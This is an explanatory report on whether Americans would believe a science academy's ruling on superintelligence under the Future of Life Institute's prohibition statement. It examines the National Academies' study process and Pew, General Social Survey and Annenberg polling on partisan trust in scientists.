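# Would a science academy's ruling on superintelligence be believed? Public and partisan trust in scientific institutions

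## What would an academy ruling on superintelligence be, and what would it mean to believe it?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In a single sentence, its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold: "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The paragraph before that sentence gives the worries behind it, which range from economic disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction.

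*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) reported the launch the same morning. The institute promoted the Statement partly through that mix of names. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, lists among the first signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It also cites a poll, which the institute released with the Statement, in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. It is unclear how many people have signed since. The Statement's own site lists 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015.

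The sentence leaves open who decides whether either condition is met. "Broad" and "strong" have no numbers attached, and the text names no panel, agency or vote. One candidate for judging the first condition is a science academy, a self-electing body of distinguished scientists that also advises government. An academy ruling would be its published conclusion on whether developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. A "safe" ruling would find that they can, and an "unsafe" ruling that they cannot yet.

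### What the Statement leaves undecided

The missing mechanism drew criticism within days. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the exchange. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global body with enormous power. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply asked for superintelligence never to be built. He objected to waiting "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence is.

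Tegmark's reply justifies signing the letter, but it is less useful to anyone who has to apply the conditions. For them, a remark by thezvi matters more. He signed the letter but doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and he writes that with most technologies people reduce the risk to a level they accept. If he is right, "safe" means "safe enough", and scientists' opinions on how much risk is acceptable count for no more than anyone else's.

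A second difficulty is that the wording requires a consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely. Scientists might establish that a safe method exists, but they have no special authority on whether every developer would use it, which depends on companies, inspectors and foreign governments. An academy could therefore confirm that a safe method exists, and on a strict reading the condition would still be unmet.

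Legislators need not use scientific consensus as a test. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes as now before committees of both chambers. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban. Experts would sit on an advisory board to the department, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, but no finding of theirs would end the ban.

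### How an academy reaches a conclusion

Among science academies, the American one has the best-documented working methods. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine grew out of the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress created by an act that Abraham Lincoln signed on 3 March 1863. The charter lets members fill their own vacancies and obliges them to investigate and report on any subject of science "whenever called upon by any department of the Government", with expenses covered but no pay. According to the National Academy of Sciences, an 1870 amendment removed the original limit of fifty members. Because members elect new members, presidents and parties cannot appoint them, and voters can neither choose nor remove the people who advise their government.

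The National Academies' main product is the consensus study report. *Our Study Process*, in an archived 2016 version, describes how they produce one. A study starts with a request, usually from a federal agency, which also pays for it. Staff and sponsor agree on a "statement of task", the exact questions the study must answer, and a committee of the governing board approves it, changes it or turns the study down. Staff then gather nominations for a study committee, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, which goes online for public comment. Committee members are unpaid. They may hold strong opinions, which the institution tries to balance, but they may not have a financial interest that the study could affect, except in rare, publicly disclosed cases.

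The committee hears evidence mostly in public and deliberates in private. A member who disagrees may publish a dissent. The draft then goes to outside experts whose names the committee does not learn until publication. The National Academies instruct these reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, even if they disagree with the conclusion. One or two further experts check that the committee has dealt with the comments. The sponsor receives the finished report and cannot suggest changes. The report then "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task", a standard phrase that appears, for example, at the front of *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017).

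This procedure would be hard to apply to superintelligence at several points. Many of the people who know most about the strongest AI systems hold shares in the companies that build them, so the committee would have to exclude them or declare exceptions. Signing the Statement would count as a point of view and would not by itself bar anyone from the committee.

The National Academies might decline to rule on whether superintelligence is safe enough. Their *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* rules out work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and commits the institution to avoiding projects that would require value judgments. Deciding what is "safe enough" requires a value judgment, and the evidence may also be insufficient. The Academies might agree to a narrower task, such as assessing what methods exist for keeping a system more capable than its makers under their control,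 and how strong the evidence is that those methods work. Their findings would inform a judgment about safety, but someone else would have to make it.

The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts* can pick topics for consensus studies, so such a study need not wait for a government request. So far the institution has kept to nearer-term questions. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) highlights reports on the future of work and on biotechnology, and a "rapid expert consultation" (a quicker format) on cybersecurity, but nothing on superintelligence.

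The National Academies use "consensus" for agreement within a committee, while the Statement asks for consensus across science. A committee could therefore issue a unanimous report while most AI researchers outside it disagreed, and an opponent could accept the report as honest but deny that it met the Statement's condition. The Statement also starts from a prohibition, so only a "safe" ruling would change what developers may do. An "unsafe" ruling, a refusal to take the question or a decade of delay would leave the prohibition in force.

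### Four things "believed" can mean

Someone who asks whether the public would believe a ruling may be asking whether people would hear of it, whether they would think the academy sincere and competent, whether they would change their own view of the risk, or whether politicians would act on it.

Suppose the National Academies published an "unsafe" ruling next spring. A woman in Ohio sees the headline but doesn't trust the academy, and decides that the committee wrote what its funders wanted. Her brother thinks the committee members are honest and able, but he is sure that nobody can foresee such a technology, so he worries no more than before. Their neighbor reads the summary, becomes alarmed and asks her senator to support a prohibition, but his party has come out against one and he votes no.

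The brother need not be stubborn. How far a trusted source should move a person depends also on where that person started, as a little arithmetic with a "safe" ruling shows. Take someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that developers can build superintelligence safely. She regards the academy as highly reliable: if it is safe, the committee will say so nine times in ten, and if it is not, the committee will wrongly say "safe" only one time in ten. After a "safe" ruling, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) gives her

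0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

She fully respects the academy and is still only half convinced. Someone who began at 50% with the same opinion of the academy would end at 90%. If that person suspected political pressure, and thought the committee would say "safe" six times in ten even when that was false, he would end at only 60%.

The last of the four can also occur without the others. In 2016 the National Academies said they produced 200 to 300 reports a year, many of which influence policy. Few members of the public could name one. *NAS COI Policy*, the National Academy of Sciences' own rules on conflicts of interest, measures a report's effect by its acceptance "in quarters where it should be influential", and adds that the process must be fair and competent and also look so. For most reports those quarters are an agency and a few congressional offices. A ruling under the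 Statement would need a far larger audience, because the second condition involves the whole public.

Each meaning of "believe" needs its own evidence. Surveys can show whether people have heard of a report. Trust is usually measured as confidence in scientists, meaning the share of people who have "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. In the United States, this confidence has divided along party lines since COVID-19. To find out whether opinions change, researchers show people a consensus message, which states how many experts agree on a fact or what an expert body has concluded, and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. The historical record can show whether politicians act. A high score on one measure is weak evidence about the next, and much discussion of "trust in science" confuses these measures.

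### Party cues, polarization and motivated reasoning

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what its supporters should think on an issue, and it can affect how they receive an academy's ruling. Most people have no settled opinion on most technical questions, and taking the word of a politician they generally agree with is easier than studying the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports positions that could become opposite cues. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Rep. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want a permanent ban, while President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Such cues can reach voters years before any academy report does.

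Polarization is the process by which the views of opposing groups move apart. American surveys usually measure it by the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, with people who lean toward a party counted as part of it. The gap can widen because one or both sides move, even while the national average holds steady.

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence or experts by whether they support what one already believes or what one's group believes. For example, a man who dislikes a ruling looks up who paid for it, but he would have read only the summary if he had liked the ruling. Following a cue is different because it requires no prior opinion and hardly any reasoning. An observer will find it hard to tell motivated reasoning from honest doubt, since the woman in the arithmetic above also discounted a verdict that went against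 her starting view, and she was right to. The test is whether someone applies the same standards to a verdict they like. This matters because a better explanation of the evidence may win over an honest doubter but do nothing for a person who is defending a side.

### Why the two conditions interact

The Statement sets separate conditions for scientists and the public, but in practice a ruling on the first would lead to a dispute over the second. Suppose two parties are of equal size, and 85% of one party's supporters accept a "safe" ruling but only 15% of the other's do. The partisan gap is 70 points and overall acceptance is 50%. Scientists might be nearly unanimous, which would meet the first condition, but the second would clearly not be met. The leaders of either party could cause this by telling their supporters to reject the ruling, which would give each of them something close to a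 veto.

Belief in the ruling would not guarantee consent either. Hardin quotes one of the signatories, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who calls superintelligent machines immoral, unnecessary and dangerous. Even if he fully believed a ruling that they were safe, it would answer only his objection that they are dangerous. People who fear for their jobs or their liberties could likewise accept every finding in the report and still refuse consent.

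Politics also affects whether the first condition is ever tested. The National Academies say their work should have a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice, and a government whose supporters had already made up their minds would have little reason to ask for it.

An "unsafe" ruling also needs to be believed, even though it would leave the prohibition in place. If Congress had written the Statement's two conditions into law, it could still repeal that law by ordinary legislation before either was met, and a majority that thought the academy was wrong or corrupt would have good reason to try.

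## How much do Americans trust scientists, and when did the parties separate?

Two organizations have polled Americans about scientists for long enough to show a trend. Pew, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, has asked since 2016. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, has asked a similar question since the 1970s in its General Social Survey, a long-running poll on American opinion. Neither question mentions academies or AI, but the answers show how many people would already be inclined to think well of scientists before an academy ruling, and how much that depends on their party.

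### Pew's series

Pew asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". Its headline figure combines the top two of four answers, "a great deal" and "a fair amount". Pew Research Center (2026) reports that this figure was 76% of adults in the early summer of 2016. It rose to 82% by late 2018, 86% in January 2019 and 87% in April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic. It then fell to 73% by October 2023, and was 77% in October 2025, the latest survey.

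Overall confidence is therefore about where it was in 2016 but ten points below its level in April 2020, so whether it has fallen depends on the starting date. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) quotes a 2025 executive order in which President Trump said that such confidence had "fallen significantly" over five years, which was true of that period.

The picture by party is very different. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, Pew's report on the October 2025 survey, give these figures for people with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists:

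| Wave | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86 | 82 | 91 | 9 |
| April 2020 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| November 2020 | 84 | 77 | 91 | 14 |
| December 2021 | 77 | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| September 2022 | 77 | 63 | 89 | 26 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 61 | 86 | 25 |
| October 2024 | 76 | 66 | 88 | 22 |
| October 2025 | 77 | 65 | 90 | 25 |

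Almost all of the change happened among Republicans, whose confidence fell 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has stayed between 61% and 66% since. Eight points of that drop came by November 2020, before any American outside a clinical trial could get a COVID-19 vaccine, so arguments over vaccine mandates can hardly explain how the decline began.

Pew asks half its respondents about "scientists" and the other half about "medical scientists", so the margin of error is about 3.5 points for each party and about 5 points for the gap between them. Small changes in the table, such as the gap's dip to 22 points in 2024 and its return to 25, could therefore be chance. The evidence for the Republican recovery in 2024 is somewhat stronger. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) called it the first uptick among Republicans since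 the pandemic began, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2024) reported that a Pew researcher described that year's rise among all adults as statistically significant.

Pew's figures may also overstate trust, because people who distrust institutions may be less likely to join a survey panel. Only about 3% of the people Pew set out to recruit ended up answering the October 2025 survey. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party, past vote and much else, but it can't weight for willingness to trust a pollster. The trend should be more reliable than the level, because the same bias probably affects every wave.

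Confidence in scientists hardly moved over the year in which the White House changed hands. It went from 88% to 90% among Democrats and from 66% to 65% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties looks more settled than a reaction to whoever is in office. Some other opinions about science do follow the presidency. In 2023, under Joe Biden, 37% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans thought that the United States was losing ground in science. In October 2025, after the Trump administration had cut research grants and the federal science workforce, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans thought so.

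Pew's headline also doesn't show how strong people's confidence is. In October 2025, 44% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in scientists, while 13% of Republicans did, down from 27% in April 2020. Over the same period, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 14% to 34%. Republicans and Democrats, including leaners, each make up 46% of adults in the survey, so roughly seven in ten Americans with little or no confidence in scientists are Republicans or lean Republican.

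### The General Social Survey

NORC's interviewers name several institutions, including "the scientific community", and ask whether the respondent has a great deal of confidence, only some confidence, or hardly any confidence in "the people running these institutions". Reports on this series usually give the share who answer "a great deal".

That share was steady for decades. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024), which analyzed the survey from 1972 to 2022, put it between 40% and 50% for the whole period. It was 48% in both 2018 and 2021. It fell to 39% in 2022, according to *Confidence in science fell in 2022 while political divides persisted, poll shows* (Burakoff, 2023). Another 48% that year had only some confidence, and 13% had hardly any.

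In 2018, before the pandemic, 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in scientists. By 2021 the share had risen to 64% among Democrats and fallen to 34% among Republicans. That 30-point gap was the largest in nearly five decades of the survey, according to the Associated Press' *Americans’ trust in science now deeply polarized, poll shows* (2022). In 2022 the share fell in both parties, to 53% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans, a gap of 31 points.

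The parties remained divided in the latest wave, from 2024. *The widening political divide over science*, a preprint that extends the analysis to that year, finds that confidence is falling among conservatives, Republicans and people who regularly attend religious services, and now also among political moderates. Still, Pearson reports that more than 80% of Americans have had at least some confidence in the scientific community in every period up to 2024.

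### Why the two series look so different

Pew's headline figure for trust in scientists in 2022 is 77%, and NORC's is 39%. Most of the difference is because Pew's figure includes people with a moderate degree of confidence and NORC's leaves them out.

Counting the same answers in both surveys reverses the order, and NORC shows more trust than Pew. In 2022, 39% gave the top answer to NORC and 28% gave it to Pew. With the middle answer included, 87% told NORC they had at least some confidence, ten points more than Pew found. The wording probably explains the gap. Pew asks whether scientists act for the public, which a person can doubt while thinking them highly capable. NORC doesn't specify what the confidence is about. Lupia, Allison and colleagues (2024) add in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* that Pew asks about scientists themselves, while NORC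 asks about the people who run scientific institutions. NORC's question therefore seems somewhat closer to one about academies.

The two headline figures also respond to different kinds of change. Someone who moves from "a great deal" of confidence to the next answer down drops out of NORC's figure but stays in Pew's. In Pew's own data, the share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence, which is NORC's cutoff, fell from 55% to 37% between November 2020 and October 2023. The share with at least a fair amount, which is Pew's cutoff, fell only from 91% to 86%.

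Two smaller differences affect the party figures. Pew groups independents who lean toward a party with that party's members, while published charts of NORC's General Social Survey often keep independents separate. Leaners are usually less partisan than declared members, so this may widen NORC's gap a little. NORC also had to change its methods in 2021 because of the pandemic, as Pearson notes, and this could partly explain the high figure for Democrats that year. But Pew recorded a similar peak among Democrats in November 2020, which suggests that much of the rise was real.

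For a ruling that the parties fight over, "a great deal" of confidence in scientists is probably a more useful cutoff than "a fair amount." A voter with a fair amount may well stop trusting an academy when a politician he likes attacks its committee, though this is a guess that neither survey question tests.

### How a steady average hid two opposite movements

The General Social Survey's figure was 48% in both 2018 and 2021, but there were changes within the parties. A hypothetical group of 1,000 adults can illustrate this, with 400 Democrats, 300 Republicans and 300 independents. These proportions are invented, but the party percentages are NORC's.

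The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community was 48% in both 2018 and 2021, but the gap between the parties tripled, from 10 points to 30. The share rose from 55% to 64% among Democrats and fell from 45% to 34% among Republicans. These changes nearly cancel out in the national figure. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Americans with 400 Democrats and 300 Republicans, 36 more Democrats and 33 fewer Republicans would have a great deal of confidence, a net gain of 3 people if independents' views stayed the same.

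In 2022 Democrats fell back to 53%, or 212 people, and Republicans fell to 22%, or 66. With the same 125 independents, the total is 403, or 40%, close to the 39% that NORC published. Most of the 2022 drop in the average therefore came from Republicans. Almost half of the Republican loss had already occurred by 2021, but a rise among Democrats had offset it, so the average had not moved.

Other researchers have found the same pattern with different data. Undark's *The Uncertain Resiliency of Public Trust in Science* (2025) describes a study of the first Trump administration in which 12% of American adults grew more skeptical of scientific expertise in response to Trump's dismissal of science, while 20% grew more trusting. Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, goes further and argues that polarization on both sides explains the whole pattern, with liberals trusting science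 more than it deserves and conservatives less. There is good evidence that liberals' confidence has risen. Milkoreit and Smith estimate that, after adjusting for age, education and other traits, a liberal's chance of having a great deal of confidence rose from 52% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, while a conservative's fell from 37% to 30%. But Hyde concedes that there is little evidence for his model of why this happens, and he offers no independent measure of how much trust science deserves. The recent decline among moderates also fits his account poorly.

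### Three dates for one separation

Researchers date the separation differently. Milkoreit and Smith, who sort people by ideology, find that liberals and conservatives began drifting apart in the 1990s, but that the gap stayed within its historical range until 2018 and was far outside it afterwards. Pearson uses the General Social Survey and dates the split between the parties to around 2005 to 2010. Pew's surveys suggest the parties separated in 2020 and 2021.

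These dates are compatible. Trust diverged between liberals and conservatives before it diverged between Democrats and Republicans, partly because the parties had not yet sorted as neatly into liberal and conservative camps. Pew began asking only in 2016, too late to capture the slow phase, and its headline measure is insensitive to the kind of change under way. In January 2019, Pew's headline gap between the parties was 9 points, but the gap in the share with "a great deal" of confidence was already 16 points, with Democrats at 43% and Republicans at 27%. The parties had been separating for a decade or more, and the pandemic turned a moderate gap into a very large one.

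Answers to a second Pew question support the date of the sudden phase. The gap between the parties on whether science has had a mostly positive effect on society was 5 points in 2016, 7 in January 2019 and 21 in February 2021. In October 2025 it was 25, with 76% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans choosing "mostly positive".

The order of the parties was reversed in the 1970s, when Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary of *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*. The article, by Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, analyzed more than fifty years of data.

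Their explanation is that voters changed parties, or "re-sorted," as Druckman told Pearson. Women, Black Americans, rural residents, religious people, people without a college degree and people in lower or working-class households had less trust in scientists than other Americans fifty years ago, and they still do. Since then, religious voters and voters without degrees have moved toward the Republicans, and graduates have moved toward the Democrats.

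A partisan gap can open in this way without anyone changing their mind about scientists, but only up to a point. Kennedy and Kikuchi report that in October 2025, 37% of college graduates had a great deal of confidence in scientists, against 23% of other adults. If every graduate were a Democrat and everyone else a Republican, education alone would produce a gap of 14 points on that answer, but the actual gap was 31. Party also mattered at each level of education: 37% of Democrats without a degree had a great deal of confidence, compared with 15% of Republicans with one. Religion would account for some of the remainder, and Schulman and colleagues give it as much prominence as education.

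Re-sorting is also too slow to explain a fall of 22 points in twenty months, though it can explain why the Republican lead of the 1970s became a Democratic one and why the parties then drifted apart. Many people who were already Republicans must have changed their minds. One sign of this is that White adults were more confident in scientists than Black adults before the pandemic, but the two groups came level afterwards, mostly because White Republicans had lost confidence. The share of White Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 85% in April 2020 to 64% in October 2025.

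The distinction matters to an academy that hopes to regain Republican trust. People who have long had little trust in scientists and now vote Republican may be hard to reach with a better report or press conference. People who trusted scientists in April 2020 and stopped within two years have at least shown that their views can change. The polls don't show how many Republicans belong to each group, because Pew publishes averages for each wave, not individuals' answers over time.

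### The gap Democrats imagine

Schulman and colleagues also found that Democrats perceive a partisan gap in trust more than twice its real size, because they greatly underestimate how much Republicans trust scientists.

Pew's figures can only illustrate the size of the mistake, because Schulman and colleagues used their own measure. In October 2025, 65% of Republicans had a fair amount of confidence in scientists, and the gap between the parties was 25 points. If Democrats were equally wrong about that gap, they would think it was more than 50 points and that fewer than 40% of Republicans had that much confidence.

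This misperception could do harm if an academy ever ruled on superintelligence. A Democratic senator who believes that most Republicans reject scientists has little reason to seek Republican support for the academy's finding, and may present it in a way that suits only her own voters. If enough of her colleagues did the same, Republicans would hear about the ruling mainly as a Democratic cause. Schulman and colleagues did not test whether the misperception has such effects.

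The Wellcome Global Monitor's figures on approval of the country's leader cannot safely be used to measure the partisan gap. Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that 74% of Americans who disapproved of their country's leader said science benefited people like them "a lot", against 44% of those who approved. The interviews took place after Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and before Biden left office, so some respondents may have had Biden in mind and others Trump.

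### Scientists compared with everyone else

Pew's data on other groups help show whether the fall in confidence in scientists was part of a general decline in trust. The table gives the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in each group. The 2020 and 2023 figures are sums of rounded percentages, so they may be off by a point.

| Group | April 2020 (%) | October 2023 (%) | Change (points) | October 2025 (%) |
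|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 87 | 73 | −14 | 77 |
| Military | 83 | 74 | −9 | 75 |
| Public school principals | 83 | 66 | −17 | 70 |
| Police officers | 78 | 69 | −9 | 70 |
| Religious leaders | 63 | 54 | −9 | 57 |
| Business leaders | 48 | 35 | −13 | 37 |
| Journalists | 48 | 42 | −6 | 47 |
| Elected officials | 36 | 25 | −11 | 27 |

Trust in every group fell between 2020 and 2023, and it has not fallen further for any of them since. Lupia and colleagues conclude from an earlier version of this series, and from the General Social Survey, that the decline is not specific to science and is similar to or smaller than the decline for other institutions. Pew's numbers support "similar" better than "smaller", because only school principals lost more points than scientists did. Relative to where each group started, however, scientists lost about a sixth of their earlier level, while elected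 officials lost nearly a third. The National Academies' own Strategic Council began the study, and a scientific institution has some interest in hearing that science is not the problem. But anyone can check the conclusion against the published figures, which mostly support it.

The General Social Survey also shows a loss of confidence across institutions. In 2022, confidence in the Supreme Court reached its lowest level in at least fifty years, Burakoff reports, and confidence in education, the press, major companies and organized religion also declined. Republicans had no particular grievance against companies or churches, so a general loss of trust must explain part of the decline in trust in scientists.

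A general loss of confidence doesn't explain the partisan gap, because it should have reduced Democrats' confidence as well, and on Pew's headline measure Democrats are almost exactly where they were in 2019. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) described the decline as part of a wider erosion of social trust, which also affected some religious groups, less educated people and racial minorities, but it named political polarization as the biggest single factor. Confidence in medicine followed the same course as confidence in science. In 2018 Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to have high confidence in medicine, but by 2022 42% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did.

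The Survey Center on American Life also found that the partisan gap depends on which scientists people are asked about. Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats of academic science, but the two parties had nearly the same confidence in research by private industry, at 58% and 59%. Many members of a national academy are university professors, which places it with the kind of science that Republicans doubt more than Democrats do.

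Scientists still rank at or near the top of Pew's list, level with the military. Among Republicans, 65% have confidence in scientists, while 27% of all adults have confidence in elected officials, the people most likely to lead an attack on an academy ruling. This comparison somewhat overstates the scientists' advantage, because voters tend to think better of their own party's leaders than of politicians in general.

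## What do people who distrust scientists object to?

About a third of Republicans and a tenth of Democrats have little or no confidence in scientists, but Pew's question doesn't cover their reasons. These people may think that scientists know less than they claim, hide their mistakes, work for a political cause, or don't care about people like them. The reason matters to an academy because a committee of distinguished experts partly answers a doubt about competence but may do nothing to reassure a voter who thinks that professors look down on her.

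Some people who lack trust in scientists have no objection to them. RAND's *Examining public trust in science*, which summarizes research for the British health foundation Wellcome, distinguishes a lack of trust from distrust. A lack of trust may come from lack of interest, while distrust involves a belief that scientists may mislead people or act in bad faith. RAND adds that researchers rarely study distrust directly. Most of the evidence therefore compares people who trust scientists more with people who trust them less, and few people in the less trusting group are outright distrusters.

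### Competence

Few people seem to doubt that scientists are intelligent. In an October 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 87% of Republicans said "intelligent" describes most research scientists well. The partisan gap on that answer was only 5 points, compared with more than 25 points on whether scientists are honest and on whether they feel superior to others.

| Description of most research scientists | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
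|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 87 | 92 | 5 |
| Skilled at working in teams | 65 | 78 | 13 |
| Good communicators | 37 | 54 | 17 |
| Closed-minded | 40 | 17 | 23 |
| Don't pay attention to society's moral values | 49 | 24 | 25 |
| Focused on solving real-world problems | 52 | 79 | 27 |
| Honest | 52 | 80 | 28 |
| Feel superior to others | 61 | 32 | 29 |

RMF24's *Wiarygodność naukowców zależy od… przypisywanych im intencji*, a Polish news report, describes a study led by Dara Wald and Shumaila Bhatti in which 927 people answered questions about scientists' motives and how far they trusted what scientists told them. Whether people thought scientists were working for the public good mattered more for trust than scientists' knowledge or experience did. Even the most skeptical respondents granted that scientists were competent.

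Competence may still matter, but almost everyone thinks scientists are competent, so it can hardly explain why some people trust them more than others do. The poll questions are also about scientists in general. Since nobody has yet built a superintelligence, a person could think scientists very clever and still doubt that anyone can foresee how one would behave. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a hint of this doubt in a survey of 4,262 UK adults, run by the Policy Institute at King's College London with the charity Sense about Science. When asked whether scientists who form a hypothesis "are just guessing", 21% agreed, 24% disagreed and 29% didn't know. Doubts about competence may well be stronger on superintelligence than these polls suggest.

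Another explanation is that people distrust scientists because they know little science. It has some support, because people who know more textbook science tend to have a better opinion of science. But The Conversation's *Why some people don't trust science* notes that giving people scientific information in controlled experiments did not change their attitudes, and that people who reject science typically believe they understand it. A longer or clearer technical report would probably not win them over by itself.

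### Honesty and self-correction

In February 2023 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,638 Americans. According to its report, *Confidence in Science Remains High, But Public Questions Adherence to Science’s Norms*, 81% regarded scientists as competent and 68% as honest. Yet 70% expected scientists not to publish a result that went against the interests of the organization running the study. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% must have thought scientists honest and also expected them to withhold such a result. Perhaps these people blame the employer more than the scientist.

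British answers are similar. In the King's College survey, 46% agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders don't like, and only 16% disagreed. People were more evenly split on other accusations. For example, 28% thought scientists ignore evidence against their own work and 33% thought they don't. Only 5% of respondents rated their overall trust in scientists at three out of ten or lower, so suspicion about funders extends far beyond people who distrust scientists.

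The National Academies can answer this objection by pointing to their rule that a study's sponsor cannot suggest changes to the finished report, but few voters are likely to know that rule. The rule also covers only the committee's conclusions. Much of the evidence about the strongest AI systems would have to come from the companies that build them, and a committee can't weigh results that a company never shares.

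### The five-factor measure

Annenberg researchers have also built a measure that separates these complaints. They group thirteen survey questions into five factors: whether people think scientists are credible, are prudent, correct their errors and overcome their biases, and whether people think scientific findings have benefited "people like me" and the country.

In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center put these questions about scientists in general to about half of a sample of 1,650 adults. Respondents rated scientists most favorably on benefit and credibility and slightly less favorably on self-correction and bias. Scientists did worst on prudence, the only factor where their rating fell on the unfavorable side of the midpoint.

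The label "prudent" loosely covers three different things. Only 16% of respondents disagreed that scientists feel superior to others, 23% disagreed that science creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones, and 26% disagreed that scientists do whatever it takes to get grants and publish, even if that means cutting corners. To accept a "safe" ruling, people would have to believe that scientists can rule out the worst unintended consequences of a new technology, so acceptance would depend on prudence, the quality people are least inclined to see in scientists. Annenberg's earlier surveys also found that the public rates scientists who work on AI lower than scientists in general on some of the five factors.

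The other half of the sample rated vaccine scientists, who, after years of false claims about their work, matched scientists in general on four factors and did better on prudence. This suggests that politicians and activists can attack a field for a long time without ruining its reputation. But these are averages for all adults, which can hide opposite shifts in the two parties.

Correcting itself may be harder for an academy than it sounds. In Annenberg's 2023 survey, 92% said it was important for scientists to be open to changing their minds on new evidence. But in 2022, 60% of Americans told Pew that changes in COVID-19 guidance had left them confused. People may want scientists to revise their views in principle but resent having to live by the revisions. The *Statement on Superintelligence* more or less requires such a revision, because an academy that now thinks superintelligence unsafe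 would one day have to announce the opposite.

### Political motives

Only 42% of Americans in Annenberg's 2023 survey said that scientists are generally "able to overcome their human and political biases", while 53% said that scientists give the public unbiased conclusions about their own field. Some people therefore seem to trust scientists' conclusions more than they trust the scientists.

Neither answer is an accusation. The 49% who told Pew that scientists' judgments are just as likely to be biased as other people's weren't necessarily accusing them either, since they may have meant only that scientists are human. The King's College survey included a harsher statement, that scientists "care more about social and political causes than about scientific progress". About 10% of people with high trust in scientists agreed, as did a quarter of those with middling trust and 40% of those with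 low trust. The low-trust group had only about 210 people, so its figure could be off by about 7 points. Political motives are therefore a common complaint among people who distrust scientists, but probably not a majority one.

People with low or middling trust were also much more likely than people with high trust to agree that too many scientists echo the consensus instead of thinking for themselves. A unanimous ruling would impress most people more than a divided one, but some of the people the academy most needed to persuade would find the unanimity suspicious.

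The belief that scientists lean left is correct in both the United States and Britain, as far as anyone has measured it. A 2009 Pew survey found that only 6% of American scientists were Republicans. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Science too driven by political causes, third of UK voters fear* (2026) reports polling that placed researchers' views to the left of the public's. One in five voters in the same research thought scientists "too woke". But some voters who see this lean still trust researchers. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* quotes a supporter of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, who considered universities very left-leaning but trusted researchers to "be fair" because "They don't have a reason to lie." She was one of 25 interviewees, but a survey of 4,173 people for the same project found that all groups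 of voters, including Reform's, trusted researchers.

### Scientists' place in policymaking

Some people trust scientists' findings but object to scientists' influence on laws. Seyd (2024) points out that trust may depend on how people see scientists' role in decisions as well as on scientists' character. Pew Research Center asked about this directly in October 2024.

| Opinion | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
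|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists should take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues | 51 | 35 | 67 |
| Scientists should establish sound facts and stay out of those debates | 48 | 64 | 32 |
| Scientists are usually better than others at making good policy decisions on scientific issues | 43 | 28 | 58 |
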